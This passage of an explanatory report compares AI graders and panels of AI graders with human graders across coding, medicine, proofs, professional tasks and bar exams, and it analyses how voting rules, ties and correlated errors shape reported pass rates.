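The other 24 points come from patches that needed more work. Some of these did not solve the problem or broke something else, so the tests should have caught them. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests were not meant to detect. Strictness probably matters most for nearly finished patches. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches but rated about 85% of them as at least 80% complete, so they often objected only to the final details.

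The AI models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR says better prompting or feedback might fix many of the rejected patches. The study measures only how often a first draft that passes the tests is ready to merge, not how often a model could produce acceptable code.

### Tests that reject working software

Test suites can also be stricter than people, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The tests came from the projects' own histories, where developers had written each one to check a particular fix, so they could fail a different fix that worked equally well.

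The audit began with an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task, and "not broken" was never their most common verdict. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which can raise the pass rate rather than lower it.

The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI estimates that only about 70% of the tasks are sound. The model must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. The tests for those tasks may have been too easy, or the model may have guessed or already known what they required.

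Datacurve found that the same benchmark's tests failed 24% of correct solutions and passed 8.5% of wrong ones. At those error rates, the measured and true pass rates would be equal at about 26%, and the tests would understate the pass rate of any better model. But a measured pass rate above 76% would also be impossible, so those error rates cannot hold for the model that reached 80.3%.

These results are compatible with METR's. Before SWE-bench Verified was released, people screened its tasks to remove tests that reject valid solutions, which may be why METR found only one such case in 27.

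### Hospital diagnoses and health advice

In medicine, most of the AI graders that researchers compared with doctors were stricter than the doctors. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) used patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For each of 300 cases, two specialists studied the record and agreed on a diagnosis. They then scored one AI model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on accuracy, alternative diagnoses, reasoning and safety. Three AI graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored the same outputs, on average, about one point lower than the specialists did.

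One point is a quarter of the score range. The study had no pass mark, but the shift would matter a great deal if a hospital approved only systems that scored at least 4.

Some of the difference may arise because the specialists had the full patient record, while the AI graders had only the reference diagnosis and the AI model's output. A doctor who knows the case may recognize that a diagnosis other than the reference is also reasonable. A grader without the record can detect the mismatch but has less basis for deciding how much it matters.

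Being stricter did not stop the AI graders from ordering the outputs much as the specialists did. For diagnostic accuracy, the rank correlation between them was 0.68. A separate group of doctors, who re-scored 30 of the outputs without seeing the patient records, reached only 0.40. A grader can therefore be a good guide to which diagnoses are better and a poor guide to how many are good enough. (The reference diagnoses may contain errors too, since a review of 20 disputed cases by senior doctors tended to favor the AI models.)

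Several studies of health advice use HealthBench, a benchmark in which physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and a grader decides whether the answer meets each one. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a study of an AI assistant for midwives in Zanzibar, tested five AI graders on 6,853 judgments that physicians had already made. The physicians had marked 77% of the criteria as met. The share was 3.8 percentage points lower for gpt-oss-120b and nearly 19 points lower for gpt-5, while the largest open models marked more criteria as met than the physicians did.

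Where the physicians agreed with one another, Ren also measured how often each AI grader reached the same verdict.

| AI grader | Agreement when physicians said "met" | Agreement when physicians said "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| Nemotron-253B | 92.9% | 55.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| gpt-5-mini | 80.7% | 69.5% |
| gpt-5 | 70.1% | 81.9% |

Ren chose gpt-oss-120b because its overall rate was closest to the physicians'. On the judgments in this table, however, Nemotron-253B is closer. The physicians marked 85.2% of these criteria as met, and the pass-rate formula gives about 86% for Nemotron-253B and 76% for gpt-oss-120b. Which grader best matches the physicians' pass rate therefore depends on whether the comparison includes the criteria that physicians dispute.

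Newer models have also graded more strictly than doctors. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan and had pairs of physicians judge answers to 77 consultations. The research team settled the physicians' disagreements and compared the resulting reference scores with those from nine AI graders (five models at various settings). All nine graders gave lower scores than the reference, by an average of between 0.05 (Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning) and 0.22 (GPT-6.1-Sol) on a scale with a maximum of 1.

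Those averages don't show how many criteria the AI graders marked as met, because some criteria describe harmful or unhelpful content and carry negative points. A grader can lower a score by marking one of these as met or by marking a positive criterion as unmet.

The graders also differed in how much of their error was strictness. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores without reasoning were 0.23 away from the reference on average and 0.19 below it, so nearly all of its error came from scoring too low. Qwen3.8-27B's scores were 0.14 away on average but only 0.05 below, because scores that were too high partly offset those that were too low.

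The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, and the reference combined their verdicts and resolved their differences. Most of the AI graders' case scores were closer to this reference than the two physicians' scores were to each other, but this does not show that AI graders are better than physicians. On the study's main measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the individual physicians scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the reference, and the best AI grader scored 0.85.

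*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians disagree in about 22.5% of cases in the original benchmark, which limits how closely any grader can match them. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, also found GPT-5.1 to be a strict grader. For all eleven models tested, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a grader the researchers aligned with physicians' verdicts.

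### Mathematical proofs

AI graders have more often been too generous with proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five AI models attempt 272 university-level problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight people with advanced training in mathematics or theoretical computer science graded the proofs from 0 to 1, with two working independently on each problem where possible. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows minor gaps in the explanation. Seven AI graders then scored the same proofs.

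| Grader | Pass rate | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

Of the three graders, DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', but it was not the most accurate. It passed slightly more flawed proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro did, and its pass rate was closer to the experts' only because it also failed more sound proofs.

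The difference also depended on the branch of mathematics. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were about 0.15 below the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept standard steps in complex analysis without a full derivation, while some AI graders penalize a missing derivation. Adjusting the pass rate in one field for a grader's strictness in another could therefore make it less accurate.

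The AI graders were still lenient when asked for a plain pass or fail. Repeated grading may not help either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), an AI grader marked one flawed proof 16 times and gave it 7 out of 7 every time, while the human mark was 5. In at least one attempt, the AI grader identified the error but dismissed it as a typo. According to the study, over-grading is the main failure of AI graders on its benchmark, ahead of random variation.

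An AI grader can also be too strict because it misjudges how serious an error is. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), an AI grader often found the same mistakes in students' work as the teaching assistants but took off more marks for them. It also expected students to spell out more of their reasoning. A graduate assistant agreed with an undergraduate assistant on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, and with the AI grader 67% of the time. For one late part of a problem, the two figures were 93% and 33%.

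Specialized graders can have more balanced errors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes ProofGrader, a system for marking proofs. Its marks were more than one point too high in 10.8% of cases and more than one point too low in 12.2%. However, ProofGrader runs on OpenAI's o3 and made the most errors on proofs that o3 had written, so balanced errors overall do not guarantee a fair comparison between models.

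The gap between AI and human graders can also depend on how good the system is. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of proofs in graph theory, GPT-5 scored 82% under an AI grader and 81% under human experts on one set of problems. It was the only model whose two scores converged. The others gave correct proofs less than a third of the time, so there were many more incorrect proofs that the AI grader could pass by mistake.

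An automated grader's marks can correlate highly with human marks and yet be consistently higher or lower. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automated grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with human marks at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of olympiad-style problems. These correlations would be the same if the automated grader had added a point to every proof's mark. The paper still recommends that people verify individual results.

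### Professional work

Agreement rates also don't show whether an automated grader is stricter or more lenient than human raters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts in each occupation compared AI models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The benchmark's automated grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

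A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Agreement is 100% minus the average difference between two graders' scores. With agreement of 65.7%, the automated grader's average score could be anywhere from 34 points below the experts' to 34 points above. Agreement was lower for the work of OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that AI models favor their own answers, which would raise those models' scores.

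The team excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks from automated grading, some because they required internet access and others because they involved programming languages that the grader could not run. The automated and expert results may therefore cover slightly different tasks.

Agreement is much higher when the criteria are factual. The criteria in *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, specify calculated values, required fields and formatting rules. The benchmark's AI grader agreed with human raters on 96.2% of verdicts, and the human raters agreed with each other on 99.8%. The share of criteria passed can therefore differ by at most 3.8 percentage points between the AI grader and the human raters. The gap could be larger for whole tasks if a task has to meet every criterion to pass.

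Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three AI models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The official committee failed all three on the written judgment, and an AI grader's evaluations often differed from the committee's.

| Work graded | Automated grader | Result compared with human graders | Study |
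|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Test suite | Pass rate 24 points higher (35 before adjustment) | METR |
| University-level proofs | DeepSeek-V3 | Pass rate 4.5 points higher | Gonzalez and colleagues |
| University-level proofs | Llama 4 Maverick | Pass rate 22.5 points higher | Gonzalez and colleagues |
| GPT-5's graph theory proofs | AI grader | Score 1 point higher | *GTBench* |
| Hospital diagnoses | Three AI graders | About 1 point lower on a scale of 1 to 5 | Bassett and colleagues |
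| Health advice | gpt-oss-120b | 3.8 points fewer criteria met | Ren |
| Health advice | gpt-5 | Nearly 19 points fewer criteria met | Ren |
| Health advice in Japan | Nine AI graders | 0.05 to 0.22 lower, with a maximum score of 1 | Hisada and colleagues |
| Tasks from 44 occupations | GPT-5-based grader | 65.7% agreement, direction unclear | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Tasks with factual criteria | AI grader | At most 3.8 points different per criterion | *MKA* |

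The sizes of the differences are not directly comparable, because the studies use different scales and models. Whether a grader is more lenient or stricter may partly depend on what it has to find. A proof passes unless the grader spots a flaw, so missing one makes the result more lenient. In HealthBench, a grader usually has to find something specific in the answer and is instructed to mark a criterion as not met if any part is missing, so overlooking something tends to make the result stricter.

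Leniency also varies by grader model. Llama 4 Maverick was the most lenient grader in both Ren's health study and the proof study by Gonzalez and colleagues.

### When the human graders disagree

Qualified people can read the same grading rules differently, but all these comparisons treat the human verdict as a single standard. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that three examiners and 26 AI models gave to the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Every grader received the question, the official grading rules, a reference answer and the candidate's answer, and gave a mark from 0 to 10.

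The examiners agreed fairly well on twelve of the answers. In the other three, the candidate reached the right conclusion but did not cite the provision that decides the case, an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. The grading rules do not specify how serious this omission is. Examiner A considered the reasoning unusable and gave the three answers marks of 1, 1 and 2, while Examiners B and C considered it good or acceptable and gave marks from 6 to 8.

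The effect on a pass rate could be large. The bar examination requires about half marks overall. If each answer needed 5 out of 10 to pass, the marks of the three examiners and the three AI graders that the researchers studied most closely would give these pass rates:

| Grader | All 15 answers | Without the three disputed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 60% | 75% |
| Examiner B | 80% | 75% |
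| Examiner C | 93% | 92% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 67% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 93% | 92% |

The 20-point gap between examiners A and B comes entirely from the disputed answers. The range among the examiners is also at least as wide as that among these AI graders, so the choice of examiner would matter as much as the choice of AI model.

On the three disputed answers, AI graders of all sizes and from many companies mostly gave marks close to the majority's. Of the 26 graders, 22 gave an average mark of at least 5, and three more averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, with an average of 2.3, though it gave one of the answers 5.5. The three AI graders in the table mentioned the missing provision every time, so they noticed the same fault as examiner A but judged it less serious.

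Researchers often choose an AI grader by testing which one agrees best with the average of a human panel. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this method filters out the minority reading. The examiners' average mark for the disputed answers was 5.1. Examiner A marked 3.7 points below that average, and B and C marked about 1.9 points above it. An AI grader that marked like A would therefore seem about twice as inaccurate as one that marked like B or C, although all three examiners are qualified to grade the exam. The three AI graders in the table averaged about 6, closer to the panel's average than any of the examiners.

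The evidence for this pattern is thin because it comes from one examiner's marks for three answers to one question. It also cannot show whether AI graders tend to side with the majority or took the more generous view of this omission. If two of the three examiners had shared A's view, most of the AI graders would have sided with the minority while giving the same marks.

Averaging the examiners' marks can also change which answers pass. One disputed answer received marks of 2, 6 and 6.5, which average 4.8. With a cut-off of 5, it would fail even though two of the three examiners would pass it.

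## How a panel's voting rule sets its pass rate

A panel's pass rate depends on its voting rule as well as on how strict its members are, as the disputed bar-exam answer shows. Even if every member has the same pass rate, the panel's rate can be very different from theirs.

### Three graders and three rules

Suppose three graders judge an output independently, and each passes it with probability p. If the panel must be unanimous, the output passes with probability p³. If one pass is enough, the output fails only when all three graders fail it, which has probability (1 − p)³, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)³.

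A majority rule requires at least two passes. Exactly two graders can pass the output in three ways, depending on who dissents, and each way has probability p²(1 − p). Adding the case where all three pass it gives:

majority = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

| Each grader | Unanimity | Majority | Any single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 22% | 66% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 34% | 78% | 97% |

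If three graders each pass 70% of responses and judge independently, their panel passes 34% when all three must approve a response and 97% when one approval is enough. Majority voting has a smaller effect, raising pass rates that are already above 50% and lowering those below it. All of these effects grow with the size of the panel. With nine such graders, the panel passes 4% of responses under a unanimity rule and 90% under majority voting.

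### Good and bad outputs

The formulas hold when all outputs have the same chance of passing. Most evaluations contain both good and bad outputs, and graders usually pass the good ones more often, so the voting rule has to be applied to each group separately.

Take the earlier example of a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If half of the outputs are good, one such grader and a panel of three would give these results:

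| | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Pass rate | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 90% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Unanimity | 73% | 3% | 38% | 85% |
| Majority | 97% | 22% | 59% | 88% |
| Any single pass | 99.9% | 66% | 83% | 67% |

Majority voting raises accuracy by eight points but lowers the pass rate by less than one. Compared with a single grader, the panel passes more good outputs, which adds 3.6 points to the pass rate, and fails more bad ones, which subtracts 4.2 points. Both changes raise accuracy, but their effects on the pass rate nearly cancel.

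They cancel less well at other true rates:

| True rate | One grader | Unanimity | Majority | Any single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 10% | 29% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 38% | 59% | 83% |
| 75% | 75% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| 90% | 84% | 66% | 90% | 96% |

When 75% of outputs are good, the single grader's false passes and false fails cancel out. The majority panel makes far fewer errors but reports a pass rate of 78%, because it wrongly passes 5.4% of all outputs and wrongly fails 2.1%. When 10% of outputs are good, a panel that must be unanimous to pass an output gives almost exactly the right pass rate, even though it fails more than a quarter of the good outputs.

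### When graders agree or differ in strictness

These calculations assume that the graders' errors are independent. If all three graders instead always gave the same verdict, every output would get either three passes or none, so every voting rule would give the single grader's pass rate, which is 60% in the example with a true rate of 50%. Real AI panels fall between these two cases. Kohli found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that nine AI graders carried about as much information as two independent ones.

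Members of a real panel also differ in strictness. However much their errors overlap, a panel that requires unanimity passes no more outputs than its strictest member, and a panel that requires only one passing vote passes at least as many as its most lenient member.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts split each reference answer into separate claims, and three AI graders decide whether a system's answer states each claim. The graders' individual pass rates were 41.7%, 53.6% and 63.5%. Under the benchmark's majority rule, the three systems tested on expert-level questions averaged about 54%. By these limits, requiring unanimity would have given at most 41.7%, and requiring only one pass would have given at least 63.5%, so the choice between those two rules could have moved the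 result by about 22 points or more.

The pass rate under majority vote was close to the middle grader's because the graders differed mainly in strictness. The strictest and most lenient graders disagreed on about 22% of the claims, almost exactly the gap between their pass rates. The strictest therefore passed almost nothing that the most lenient failed, and the middle grader usually had the deciding vote.

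A majority vote can also pass more outputs than the panel's average member does. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI graders judge 3,241 programs, of which 80.4% passed a full test suite. The graders' pass rates ranged from 47% to 90% and averaged 70%. The error rates Shu reports imply that the majority passed about 79%, close to the true rate. The most accurate grader judged more programs correctly than the panel did (about 87%, compared with 82%), but its pass rate was nine points too high.

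### The Condorcet jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for panels is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, a larger group with an odd number of voters is more likely to choose correctly than a smaller one, and the probability of a correct decision approaches 1 as the group grows.

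If p is each voter's chance of being right, the majority formula above gives the probability that a group of three reaches the correct decision. Voters who are right 70% of the time reach the correct decision 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% in a group of nine. If each voter is more often wrong than right, adding voters makes the group's decision less likely to be correct.

Independence is hard to achieve because voters who rely on the same misleading evidence can make the same mistake, even if secret voting stops them from influencing one another. In an AI evaluation, an error in the answer key could mislead every grader. The encyclopedia describes a more realistic version of the theorem in which larger groups are still more reliable, but only up to a limit set by how often the voters' shared circumstances favor the right answer.

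The competence assumption can also fail when a grader's overall accuracy is above 50%. A common version of the theorem requires voters to be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For graders, this means sensitivity and specificity must both exceed 50%. Many of the AI graders that Jain and colleagues tested on programming feedback did not meet this condition.

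Suppose three independent graders each have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, and 92.5% of the outputs are good, as in that study. A majority vote passes 84% of the bad outputs, compared with 75% for a single grader. Accuracy still improves, from 90.7% to 93.2%, because good outputs are so common. But the pass rate rises from 94.4% to 98.4%, further from the true 92.5%.

The theorem is about how often a panel is right, but the error in a pass rate depends on the balance between false passes and false fails. If sensitivity and specificity both exceed 50% and errors are independent, a very large panel makes almost no errors of either kind, so its pass rate approaches the true rate. For a panel of three or five, the theorem does not guarantee a more accurate pass rate than a single grader's.

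The same reasoning applies to repeated votes by one grader. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) took up to nine votes from GPT-OSS-120B on each grading criterion for a set of coding tasks. On the 80% of criteria where the model was usually right, the majority of seven votes was correct 99.6% of the time. On the rest, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven. Some of this difference arises because the same nine runs were used to sort the criteria into the two groups.

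### Averages, medians and cut-offs

Many graders give scores instead of pass/fail verdicts, so a panel can combine the scores before applying a cut-off. Some of the options in Microsoft's panel tool are equivalent to voting rules with the same cut-off. Using the lowest score is the same as requiring a unanimous pass, because the lowest score reaches the cut-off only if every score does. Using the median of an odd number of scores gives the same result as a majority vote, because the median reaches the cut-off only if more than half of the scores do.

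Averaging the scores can let one very generous or very harsh grader outweigh the other two, because an average also depends on how far each score is from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 average 0.57 and pass, although two of the three graders would fail the output. The reverse happened to the bar-exam answer, where one low mark brought its average below the cut-off.

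A median limits the influence of such a grader. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a system for rating how harmful medical answers are, uses the median of five AI graders for this reason. If four graders give a harm score of 0.1 and the fifth gives 0.6, the average is 0.2 but the median is 0.1. Two unreliable graders can still shift the median, so the paper's claim that they cannot corrupt the verdict is too strong. If both score too high, the median moves from the middle of the other three scores to the highest of them, which may be enough to cross a cut-off.

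Some tools can also pass an output if any one grader passes it. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run graders in sequence and stop at the first pass. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* gives the example of an exact text match followed by an AI grader, which saves money because the AI grader judges only the outputs that fail the match. But a bad output that fails one grader can still pass the next, so the documentation warns against putting a lenient grader early in the sequence.

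### Ties and missing verdicts

A panel with an even number of graders also needs a rule for ties. If two independent graders each pass an output with probability 70%, both pass it 49% of the time, both fail it 9% of the time, and they split 42% of the time. The pass rate is 49% if ties count as fails and 91% if they count as passes. If the evaluator leaves out tied outputs, the pass rate is 49 ÷ 58, or 84%.

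Ties can be common. In the study by Shaik and colleagues, each pair of the three graders disagreed on about 11% to 22% of the claims. With a panel of two, the rule for ties could therefore have changed the pass rate by about 11 to 22 percentage points.

A panel of three can also tie if one grader crashes or returns an unreadable verdict. Evaluation tools handle these cases differently. In Microsoft's tool, the remaining graders decide, and if they tie, their average score settles the result. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect requires a majority of the full panel and otherwise leaves the output unscored. MLflow, an open-source tool for evaluating AI applications, breaks ties by alphabetical order, according to its source code, which puts "fail" before "pass" and "false" before "true". It stops with an error if any verdict is missing.

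| Verdicts | Microsoft's majority option | Inspect | MLflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, fail | Average score decides | Unscored | Fail |
| Pass, pass, missing | Pass | Pass | Error |
| Pass, fail, missing | Average score decides | Unscored | Error |
| Pass, missing, missing | Pass | Unscored | Error |

Unscored outputs affect the pass rate because they are excluded from the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four outputs: one correct, one incorrect, one whose grading crashed and one with an unreadable verdict. Inspect reports 50% accuracy, but it would report 25% if the two unscored outputs counted as fails.

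Losing a grader can also make a panel systematically stricter or more lenient. Under unanimity, the panel becomes more lenient because there is one fewer grader who could fail the item. With three independent graders that each pass 70% of items, losing one raises the panel's pass rate from 34% to 49%. Under majority voting with an odd panel, losing one grader can change the result only if the vote was decided by a single ballot, as it was for 16% of the programs in Shu's study. If ties count as fails, the result can change only from a pass to a fail, so the panel becomes stricter.

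A single grader also has a limited effect when a panel uses the median. In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), four AI graders rated the difficulty of each submission and the panel took the median. Removing one grader changed the outcome in 3.8% of cases. The pass rate would change by less if some of those cases went from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

A panel may also exclude a grader on purpose. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median of three AI graders' scores, or the average of two if one is recused. With only two scores, the panel loses the median's protection against one extreme score, so systems graded by two members are judged slightly differently from those graded by three.

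### Discussion before the vote

Graders can also discuss an output before they vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that members share evidence and arguments during discussion, so their judgments tend to become more alike. If everyone ends up agreeing, all voting rules give the same pass rate, but it may differ from the rate without discussion. Discussion can matter a lot under a unanimity rule, which many criminal juries use, because one member who changes their mind can decide the outcome.

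*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion with simple voting rules. Panels of AI models looked for faulty steps in 200 solutions to advanced mathematics problems, in which people had already labeled the errors. Each model first listed faults on its own, then debated them with the others. A moderator, another AI model that could see the debate but not the solution, kept a fault if a majority endorsed it or nobody contested it.

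A step passes if the panel finds no fault in it. The study's precision and recall figures imply these approximate pass rates for two of its panels:

| What makes a step fail | Five leading models | Five smaller open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | 58% pass | 58% pass |
| A majority flags it | 69% pass | 83% pass |
| Any one model flags it | 49% pass | 56% pass |
| The panel keeps the fault after discussion | 53% pass | 59% pass |

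The majority rule made the panel of five smaller models very lenient. Each model found only 34% to 50% of the faulty steps, and they often found different ones, so three of the five rarely flagged the same step. Discussion brought the pass rate close to the human figure, but so did failing every step that at least one model had flagged.

Part of the difference between discussion and majority voting comes from the moderator's rule, under which a fault found by only one model could count if nobody objected. A majority vote would have discarded that fault. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain in accuracy to pooling the models' separate findings. Discussion was less accurate than simple pooling for two of their six panels.

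## What changes when an AI panel replaces one AI grader

Evaluators replace a single AI grader with a panel mainly because different models may make different mistakes, which a vote can cancel out, and because no one model's preferences then decide the result. Experiments since 2024 have found that panels usually judge better than their average member. They outperform their best member much less often, because AI models tend to be wrong about the same outputs.

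### The case for several small models

Much of the later work on panels responds to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Cohere. The paper compared GPT-4, then the usual AI grader, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies. On questions with known answers, each grader saw the reference answer and judged a response correct or incorrect, and the panel's verdict was its majority vote.

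The study measures agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The columns show results for three sets of factual questions.

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
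| Average of the three small models | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on all three sets. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4 with smaller models rather than from voting. On Natural Questions, the small models' average agreement with people was 0.109 higher than GPT-4's, and voting added another 0.027. Voting added a similar amount on the other two sets, which was enough for the panel to narrowly beat its best member on TriviaQA but not on HotpotQA.

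GPT-4's low scores were partly due to its instructions. Verga and colleagues suspected that the model was drawing on its own knowledge instead of just comparing the response with the reference answer. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, level with GPT-3.5.

The researchers also compared the pass rate that each grader reported for each tested model with the pass rate that human annotators reported, using questions that take several steps to answer. Across the tested models, the standard deviation of the difference was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 points for GPT-3.5, the least consistent grader. Comparisons between models are fairer when this difference varies less.

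The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4, but only because its members were small models. A panel of three leading models costs about three times as much as one of them, so the extra graders need to improve the grading enough to justify the expense.

### Shared errors and the effective number of graders

A vote removes errors only if the panel members make them on different outputs. To measure this, researchers record whether each grader was right or wrong on each output, then calculate the correlation between the errors of each pair of graders. The correlation is 0 if two graders' errors coincide no more often than expected by chance, and 1 if the graders are wrong on exactly the same outputs.

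Averaging k independent errors of equal size divides their variance by k. If every pair of errors has correlation φ, the variance of the average is instead (1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k times the variance of one error. An average of n independent errors would have 1 ÷ n times that variance, so setting the two equal shows how many independent graders the panel is worth:

effective number of graders = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

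The result is k when φ is 0 and 1 when φ is 1. When φ is above 0, adding graders cannot raise the result above 1 ÷ φ.

| Average correlation (φ) | 3 graders | 5 graders | 9 graders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In May 2026 Kohli applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled the same pairs, and a grader was wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. The average correlation between the graders' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, independent graders. Panels of five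 were already equivalent to 1.96 on average.

Some items are hard for everyone, which would make errors coincide even if the models had nothing else in common. To allow for this, Kohli simulated nine independent graders with the same error rates as the real ones at each of three levels of human disagreement. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real majority. Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what AI models find hard, so shared difficulty may explain more of the gap than the simulation suggests.

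Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and raising the temperature barely changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since the average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

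Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, but the effective number of independent graders was also low on clearer cases. It was 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, it was 1.99, even though the panel was right 92.7% of the time. People's errors seem to overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the sentence tasks.

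Adding many more models barely helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) tested 32 models from ten companies, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same kinds of task. By the formula above, the 32 graders were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.2 independent ones. But the count depends on what the panel is for. When the aim was to reproduce the proportion of people who chose each label, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human annotators.

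A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a more accurate pass rate, because graders with uncorrelated errors could still all be too lenient.

### The best member and the average member

On Kohli's main data set, the panel was about as accurate as its best member (72.0% against 71.8%). On the other three data sets, the best member was clearly more accurate than the panel (84.2% against 77.7%, 91.2% against 88.7%, and 95.5% against 92.7%). Giving extra weight to the more accurate graders hardly changed the result. On the main data set, removing a grader made the panel more accurate in six of nine cases.

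Supporters of panels can reply that nobody knows in advance which member is best. Kohli acknowledges that finding out requires reference judgments. Without them, an evaluator is choosing between a panel and a grader picked more or less at random, so it is fairer to compare the panel with its average member. Kohli's nine graders averaged 67.5% on the main data set, 4.5 points below the panel.

Two studies of safety evaluation had similar results. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had AI models grade chatbots' replies to messages simulating users with psychosis. Clinicians helped write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Qwen model and Kimi K2 each answered all seven questions for 64 replies, making 448 judgments per model. Two people without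 clinical training supplied the reference judgments and settled their disagreements together.

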